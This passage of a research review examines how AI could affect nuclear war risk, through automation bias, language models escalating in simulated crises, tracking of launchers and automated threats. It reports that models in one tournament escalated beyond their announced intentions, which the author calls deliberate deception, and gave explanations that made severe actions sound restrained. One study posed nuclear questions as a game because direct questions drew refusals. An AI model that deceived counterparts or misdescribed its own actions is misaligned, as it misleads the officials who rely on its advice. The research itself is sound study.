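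*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends exercises in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. Exercises for warning crews would need to mix convincing false alarms with correct ones that look suspicious. Otherwise crews could learn to reject the AI's alarms by default.

A display could state how reliable a system is or how sure it is of a particular warning, but the evidence that this makes people question the system is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn found that describing the AI as well tested changed how often the public followed it by less than two percentage points, although the cadets responded much more strongly. The robot in the drone simulation told participants that it could make mistakes, but they still gave way most of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*,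 another medical review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Explaining an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A nuclear warning display that showed a single probability would also mix the sensor evidence with an assumption about how likely an attack was beforehand. Showing the two separately would be more useful, because an officer who disagreed with the assumption could see how much the result depended on it. None of these experiments tested such a display.

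**Independent channels.** The case for separate sources of warning is the strongest of the four, because a separate sensor gives people something to check the AI against, although the case is based on probability and past false alarms rather than these experiments. If the sources disagree, crews need time and a rule for what to do next.

One way to require a second judgement is to make people reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this makes people rely less on wrong advice. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered before they received advice, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones. Answering first therefore gives only partial protection, especially when people are unsure of their answer.

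A second officer could help if they worked from different data and did not know the first officer's conclusion. But the second judgement would take some of the few minutes available.

No public study appears to have tested any of these remedies with working nuclear warning crews. Tao's experiment had a nuclear scenario and a time limit, but it was a survey of mostly untrained people. The aircraft experiments put future officers under time pressure, but did not involve a nuclear decision. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would also have to include long uneventful periods, because a crew might work with a system for years before the system made a serious mistake. Participants in these experiments met wrong advice within minutes.

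## Do language models escalate in simulated nuclear crises?

The harm automation bias could do depends on the advice people receive. Large language models can summarise a crisis and propose responses, so researchers have put them in simulated crises to see which actions they choose. In some simulations the models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and in others they hardly ever did. The results seem to depend at least as much on the simulation's design as on the model.

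Two studies from 2024 began this line of research. In one, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. In that kind of training, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more like the ones rated highly. The other 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts,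 and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more detailed nuclear simulation in early 2026. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn had four steps:

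1. Each model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at the same time and updated each side's territory and forces.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a value that the program used for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration had a value of 125, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the choice with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the new action but did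 not learn that it was an accident.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which means a limited strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
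| Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure counts games rather than decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11% of its actions. Payne's scale also ranks two kinds of threat against cities above a limited strike, so some actions at or above that level were threats, and the figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

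Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, including announcements and threats as well as strikes, and found that opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of them. For actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, the paper gives a rate of 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28) in another. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But this measure would count an opponent that stayed at the same level as a failure of deterrence, even though deterrence is meant to stop an opponent from going further. The result is better evidence that threats rarely made opponents back down than that they had no effect.

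GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against the other models and reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. In one game, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would gain control of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and won the game after choosing a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

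The other models misjudged GPT-5.2 because of its earlier restraint. In a game about a government's survival, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted another conventional move on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Someone who had worked with a model only in calm conditions could similarly misjudge what it would recommend in a severe crisis.

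Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. Payne describes this as deliberate deception to gain an advantage.

### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's scoring made escalating much further than the opponent a good way to win. The side that chose the action with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. But both sides lost forces when they fought, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

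The scoring could also explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that a concession would usually have lost territory, and the rules did not reward peace.

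Another rule favoured using nuclear weapons early, because a threat to destroy cities had little effect on territory unless one side had already carried out at least a limited nuclear strike. Payne included the rule to separate threats from use.

Payne also assigned each leader a personality. One was cautious and worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini's remark that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool" therefore partly repeats its assigned role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is good evidence that the models differed, but it does not show how aggressive any of them would have been if both leaders had been cautious.

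The scenarios added more pressure. In one, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, he mentioned the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, but said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national destruction. A model that followed these instructions closely would have had good reason to escalate.

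Both of these scenarios had deadlines, which makes it hard to know why GPT-5.2 changed. If deadlines made no difference and each game were an independent test, there would be only about a 3% chance that its six losses would include all four games without a deadline. Something about the deadline games probably did matter, but it could have been the higher stakes. Payne acknowledges this problem, and also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the deadline was not enforced and GPT-5.2 held back. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne does not list that scenario among the open-ended games.

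The accidents made the results look more violent than the models' choices. According to the LessWrong post, there were 46 accidents, and every one made an action more extreme. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened when accidents changed GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne explains this clearly, but also writes in one passage that GPT "proved willing" to go that far.

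Accidents are reasonable to simulate, since leaders may not be able to tell a mistake from an attack. But in the six best-known near misses, forces never carried out a larger attack than their leaders had ordered. Most of the near misses involved a false or misunderstood warning, which Payne's simulated accidents did not include.

### Single questions about real countries

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), asked models for advice instead of having them compete. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, of which 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000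 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions to a nuclear-armed country: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

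The models often changed their recommendations when asked the same question again. They gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. That figure is consistent with fairly stable answers, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row for about 44% of prompts. But for 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

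The most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses. DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations were less consistent. For 78% of them, it gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in at least one other run.

The country receiving the advice mattered more than the wording. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The scenarios were otherwise the same, but the differences do not prove that the models were biased, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers advising China, 25% mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

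An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found a different pattern. Its seven older models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter. The benchmark covered escalation more generally and used different models and scenarios, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a pattern found in one test may not carry over to another.

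Even within the 2026 benchmark, a model's behaviour on one subject did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. A military that tested a model only on crises could miss how it behaves on arms control.

The multiple-choice format left out many actions an adviser might suggest, such as a private message to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed option, often with a condition attached. The researchers did not collect answers from people, so the benchmark cannot show whether human experts would recommend nuclear threats more or less often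 than the models.

### Why the two studies look so different

| | Payne's tournament | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Lead a country in a contest | Recommend one action |
| Length | Up to 40 turns | One answer |
| Opponent | Another model, or a copy of itself | None |
| Countries | Two fictional powers | Real countries |
| Scoring | Territory won or lost | No correct answer |
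| Main result | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 95% of games | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

Part of the gap arises because the 95% figure counts Payne's games, while the 2% figure counts individual answers in the other study. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one. With a 10% chance, 96% would. The models in Payne's games were therefore more likely to use nuclear weapons, but the difference per choice is much smaller than comparing 2% with 95% suggests.

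In a long contest, each side also has to react to the other's moves. If one side escalates, the other starts its next turn in a worse position. In the benchmark, a model never had to deal with the consequences of its last answer.

The players' goals may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

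This is only suggestive, because League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. The goal was also not the only difference from Payne's games, because the players could describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying the goal and the format separately.

Another explanation is that models learn to escalate from their training text. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that the public literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on credible threats. Officials express more of their doubts in private. Models may therefore have learned from a misleading picture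 of how leaders think.

This is plausible, but training alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the two large studies. It rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. The rules cannot explain everything either, since models behaved differently under the same rules. Training probably affects how readily a model escalates, and the task probably affects whether escalation looks like the right answer.

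### How the prompt changes the advice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects models' advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the situation as a game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

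When the country was already certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40% of English runs but in none of the Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs. When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. The language made much less difference when a strike was the only way to win.

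Five models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a nuclear strike in most runs, regardless of language. GPT-5.2's rate was between 93% and 100% in every condition, compared with under 2% for nuclear use in the benchmark. This gap is the clearest sign of how much the task affects the results, because Touchent made a nuclear strike free of risk and told the models to win.

Touchent tested why Japanese made a difference by keeping the prompt in English and telling Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a strike in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The language of reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. But the instruction to reason in English also raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so even a request for careful analysis can have a large effect.

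When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often mentioned moral costs and millions of deaths, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data. The effect was clear only in the three Claude models and one Gemini model, so the experiment does not show that switching to Japanese would make every model safe. Still, tests in English may not predict the advice models give in other languages.

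Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| An instruction to balance goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 28% |
| Less randomness in the model's choice of words | 48% |
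| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, though the unchanged model had taken only about six across ten simulations. Conflicts still escalated during the 14 days, but by the end they had escalated about 40% less than with the unchanged model.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate can change. But they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a lower score might mean good judgement or giving in. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could also be changed to make it more aggressive. In the benchmark, adding two sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight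 models four to eight percentage points more likely to choose nuclear options.

Less randomness would also make a model's answers more consistent, which could help with the problem Jensen and colleagues found. However, a bad recommendation would still be bad, and an official might trust it more because the model kept repeating it.

### What such advice might do to people

None of the models in these studies controls nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he said models already advise human strategists and influence their discussions. In Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, the nuclear security expert Tong Zhao says major powers use AI in wargames, but it is uncertain how much they use it in actual military decisions.

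To judge whether a model's advice would make a crisis worse, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, provide one of the few comparisons between models and people. They gave six models the same briefings and options as teams of students in four simulations, none of them a nuclear crisis, covering the Middle East, the Arctic, tensions over Taiwan and an American wildfire.

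The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions, but only 16 to 33% in the second round. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire scenario, where it was highest, had only one round. But second-round agreement was still about what random guessing would produce, since each decision had three to six options. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Some models were more severe than the students and others were less severe, so the study doesn't provide evidence that models in general escalate more than people. It also provides little evidence about experienced officials.

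The models' explanations were more reassuring than their actions. Solopova and colleagues found that the explanations mostly emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the actions became more severe. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 described its campaign of several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A busy adviser who read the explanation first might not notice how severe the recommended action was.

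Supporters think models would be more useful as analysts. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes using several models to examine millions of scenarios, including how an adversary might see events and how a war might end. Human staff would still make the decisions. This could reveal options that a small team would miss. But League and Dawson warn that running one model many times repeats its biases, so an error repeated across millions of scenarios could look like strong evidence.

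There is very little research on people using such advice in a nuclear crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés played against a Russia run by AI rather than taking advice from the model. The experiments on automation bias, such as Kahn and colleagues' test of West Point cadets, did study advice. However, only the survey about a possible North Korean launch involved a nuclear decision, and most of its participants had no relevant expertise.

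The tests are also becoming outdated, since the newest models these studies name date from early 2026 and companies have since released others. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios and studying whether models' tendencies change people's decisions. A useful experiment would give similar groups of officials the same crisis, with each group getting advice from a language model, a human analyst or nobody. Researchers could vary how aggressive the advice was and record whether officials rejected a bad recommendation, followed it, or chose something milder but still more dangerous than they would have chosen without advice.

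## Could automated threats and easier targeting make a first strike more tempting?

A leader could start a nuclear war because striking first seemed safer than waiting, even without a false alarm or bad advice. AI could make a first strike more tempting by helping one side find the weapons the other would use to retaliate. It could also let a government threaten to fire automatically, which might make the threat more believable but an accidental war more likely.

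### When striking first looks better than waiting

A small model shows what crisis stability depends on. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance *p* that the other side is about to strike. If the leader strikes first, the country suffers a loss *F* in the war that follows. If the leader waits, the country suffers a larger loss *S* if the other side strikes and loses nothing if it does not. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p* × *S*, and striking first looks better when:

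***p* > *F*/*S***

*F* is smaller than *S* if a first strike would destroy weapons that would otherwise hit the leader's own country. For example, with *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, the threshold is 0.6. If both sides have secure forces, a first strike achieves little, so *F* might be 95 and the threshold 0.95. A leader would then have to be almost certain of an attack for striking first to look better.

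In the thesis experiment about a North Korean crisis, the AI estimated a 67% chance of a launch. That estimate would favour a first strike if the threshold for striking were 60%, but not if it were 95%. Secure forces raise the threshold, so they also give some protection against bad advice.

In the model, a leader loses nothing by avoiding war, but a real leader might expect to lose territory or power by waiting. If that loss is *C*, the threshold becomes (*F* − *C*)/(*S* − *C*). With *C* = 20, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when forces are vulnerable, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when they are secure.

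The model also treats *p* as fixed. In a real crisis, one side might prepare its forces in case of an attack, and the other might take this as a sign that an attack was coming and prepare its own forces. Each side's estimate of *p* would then rise even if neither wanted war.

Third parties are missing too. Johnson describes how Pakistan's defence minister responded in 2016 to a false news report that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power.

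Leaders have other choices besides striking and waiting, such as negotiating or hiding their forces, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war regardless of the numbers. The threshold measures temptation and can't be used to predict what a leader would do.

### How AI could make hidden weapons easier to find

Many nuclear powers keep weapons on submarines or mobile launchers because they are harder to target than silos. An attacker who misses even a few of these weapons faces retaliation, which keeps *F* high. AI could lower *F* by searching large amounts of sensor data for the submarines and launchers.

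*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project of the late 1980s that tried to use the AI of the time to target Soviet mobile launchers. The software would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to carry out.

Geist and Lohn wrote their RAND report after three workshops in 2017, where nuclear and AI specialists discussed the period up to 2040. The specialists seemed to agree that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely but disagreed about how. Some thought AI would never have enough data to tell real launchers from decoys. Others feared that even software that barely worked would alarm adversaries. A third group expected adversaries to trick the software, which could make a crisis safer or more dangerous.

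Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. In the model, a leader who believed *F* was 60 would be tempted to strike at *p* = 0.7. If the software had missed so many launchers that *F* was really 95, striking would start a much worse war than the leader expected.

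Fear that the United States could track its mobile missiles may already have changed Russia's plans. According to Geist and Lohn, Russia once expected these missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo missiles. Instead, it invested in a new silo missile, Sarmat, and appeared to be relying more on launching during an attack. Geist and Lohn thought this could put Russian leaders under great pressure to fire first in a crisis.

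*Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the argument to all nuclear powers. If AI made it easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, each country would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously, and forces would move towards hair-trigger alert.

A threatened country could also disperse its forces. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which Russia launches a nuclear missile that can fly for a long time early in a crisis so that an attack cannot destroy it on the ground. This could deter an enemy or look like preparation for an attack, as could sending out submarines or mobile launchers.

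Dispersing launchers during a crisis could give the enemy a reason to strike before they are hidden. Suppose the enemy would strike first if it put the chance of being attacked above 0.6, and hiding the launchers would raise that threshold to 0.95. If the sight of launchers leaving their bases made the enemy put the chance at 0.7, it would have a reason to strike while they were still moving, but not once they were hidden. Dispersing forces before a crisis avoids this dangerous period.

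### Why a disarming strike would still be difficult

Finding most of a country's weapons isn't enough for a successful first strike. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which takes the threat seriously, explains that an attacker would have to track mobile launchers in real time and destroy them all within minutes. A launcher is easy to hit once the attacker knows its current position. Silos stay in one place, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles can be launched fastest in response. Missile defences would help the attacker by intercepting some of the surviving missiles.

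Small arsenals are at greater risk than large ones. If an attacker had a 95% chance of locating each launcher, independently of the others, it would have a 60% chance of finding all of a country's launchers if there were ten, but only a 0.6% chance if there were 100. Even with a 99% chance of locating each one, it would find all 100 only 37% of the time. Geist and Lohn noted that the United States wanted to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and that Russia and China feared the same technology could eventually threaten their own.

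Launchers also move. One driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. An attacker would need weapons that were closer or could change course. Horowitz and colleagues accept that AI could help locate launchers and submarines, but stress that an attacker would need the information in real time.

Submarines are even harder to find. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed the technologies expected to expose them and found only one use of AI that improved detection, which was analysing sounds from passive sonar (underwater microphones that send out no signal). The paper judged the improvement to be gradual and a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. AI is improving so quickly that forecasts over decades are uncertain, but even better software cannot recover sounds that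 do not reach the microphones.

A country can also deceive the software. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect. At one of the RAND workshops, a group that included an expert on this technique argued that states would use such methods to hide their launchers. Participants at another workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communication links that the AI relied on. That could work, but attacking an enemy's satellites during a crisis might look like the start of a first strike.

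A country could also retaliate without missiles. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists torpedoes aimed at the coast, stealth bombers and weapons smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. Some of these would create new dangers. For example, a country that discovered a smuggled bomb might conclude that a war had begun.

For a country with missile submarines at sea, these obstacles should keep *F* close to *S* for a long time, but its leaders might still fear that they won't. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the two researchers argue that AI will probably not end deterrence but could lead to arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

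### Giving up control to make a threat believable

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader could make such a threat believable by giving up some control over what happened next.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell Schelling's example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which makes an accident more likely, and the other might give in to prevent one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

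In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could work in the same way, because a computer would not hesitate before starting a suicidal war unless someone had programmed it to hesitate.

An automated nuclear threat works only if the other side believes that the government making it can't call it off, and a government cannot easily prove that its software has no hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the other side need only think there is some chance that the system is real and switched on. A government could make this more believable with a test or with public and private statements. But if both sides automate their threats this way, neither can back down to prevent a war.

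The Soviet Perimeter system and the proposed American "dead hand" were both meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a government could also use automation to support aggression, for example by threatening anyone who came to the defence of a neighbour it had invaded.

In the model, automatic retaliation has two opposite effects. It raises *F* for an enemy, who would face retaliation even after killing the country's leaders. But if the system might fire by mistake, it also raises the enemy's estimate of *p*. Geist and Lohn similarly write that overwhelming automatic retaliation is best for deterring a surprise attack, but is "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides move their nuclear forces to send signals and the chance of unintended escalation rises.

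### Would people give in to an automated threat?

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested Schelling's logic in three experiments, two with the British public and one with Members of Parliament. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

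Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed this line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The first survey told them explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might have an override. The sample of MPs was small, so they showed each MP both versions, in random order.

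| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change, at about 39% |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO did not cross it | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

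In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% of each group still supported crossing it, so even the automated threat left many people undeterred. In the second survey, people again found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The stark wording about a computer making the final decision may have contributed to the first survey's result.

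The MPs were less willing to cross the line, although they did not think an automated launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. A 9-percentage-point change is equivalent to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and the average shift on the full seven-point scale was 0.18 points.

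*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* summarises the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first survey found both effects clearly.

Backing down makes sense only if it lowers the risk of nuclear war. But in the first survey's answers about accidents, automation raised the perceived risk by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and about 13 if it did not. By those estimates, automation made the crisis more dangerous either way, and gave NATO no more reason to back down unless Russia would then switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could still push people to give in. That fear could also raise a nuclear-armed opponent's estimate of *p* and make a first strike more tempting.

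Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated threats to cause a backlash, with people seeing Russia as more threatening, supporting more military spending and opposing nuclear disarmament more strongly. None of these attitudes differed significantly between the automated and non-automated threats. The earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop*, did find a backlash when it compared explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, with a vague warning. The explicit threat, rather than the automation, seems to have caused that backlash. Schwartz and Horowitz note that any nuclear threat may have made people so hostile that automation could add little.

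### What the survey answers can show about leaders

The surveys measure how people react to a written description of a threat. This is useful because no government has openly tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear system, and leaders pay attention to public opinion. Some evidence also suggests that politicians respond to experiments much as the public does. *Out of the Loop* cites a review of 162 paired experiments in which more than 98% of the effects had the same direction in both groups. But other studies found large gaps between the public and elites in their support for using nuclear weapons.

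MPs are closer to power than the public, but most are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision in a crisis. A prime minister would have advisers, allies to consult and much more at stake than someone filling in a survey. The scenario also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real leader would have some doubt. Automation might have less effect if leaders suspected a bluff, though being unable to tell might itself frighten them.

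The experiments also cover only the target of a threat, so they do not show that a leader would want to build such a system. Geist and Lohn point out that American and Soviet officials guarded their power to decide on a launch and were reluctant to entrust it to computers. In the Estonia scenario, an ordinary aircraft mistaken for a NATO bomber might trigger a launch that the leader did not want.

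### What players did with a cyber weapon

A wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides evidence on how people behave when they think they can disarm an opponent. It involved 580 players in 115 teams, at places including military colleges, universities and a US nuclear weapons laboratory. More than half were senior professionals, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

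Each team acted as the government of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took control of the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, a command system vulnerable to a similar attack, both or neither.

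In the model, the cyber weapon lowered *F*. The weakness should have made waiting seem more dangerous, so many theories predicted that it would lead teams to strike early. The results supported the drop in *F* much more than the predicted early strikes.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used them, as did 11% of those with both the cyber weapon and the weakness. None of the teams without the cyber weapon did, including those with only the weakness. Many players with a weakness said it made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work.

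The cyber weapon also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those that also had the weakness. Of the 43 teams whose plans described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 19 combined the cyber weapon with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Such attacks could start a nuclear war even if the team did not intend to use its own nuclear weapons.

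Overconfidence seems to have been part of the reason. The researchers described the cyber weapon and the weakness in almost the same words, including how uncertain their effects were. Players still tended to trust their own weapon and play down the threat to themselves. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon added one to their plans anyway. Leaders with an AI tracking system might similarly overestimate how many launchers it had found.

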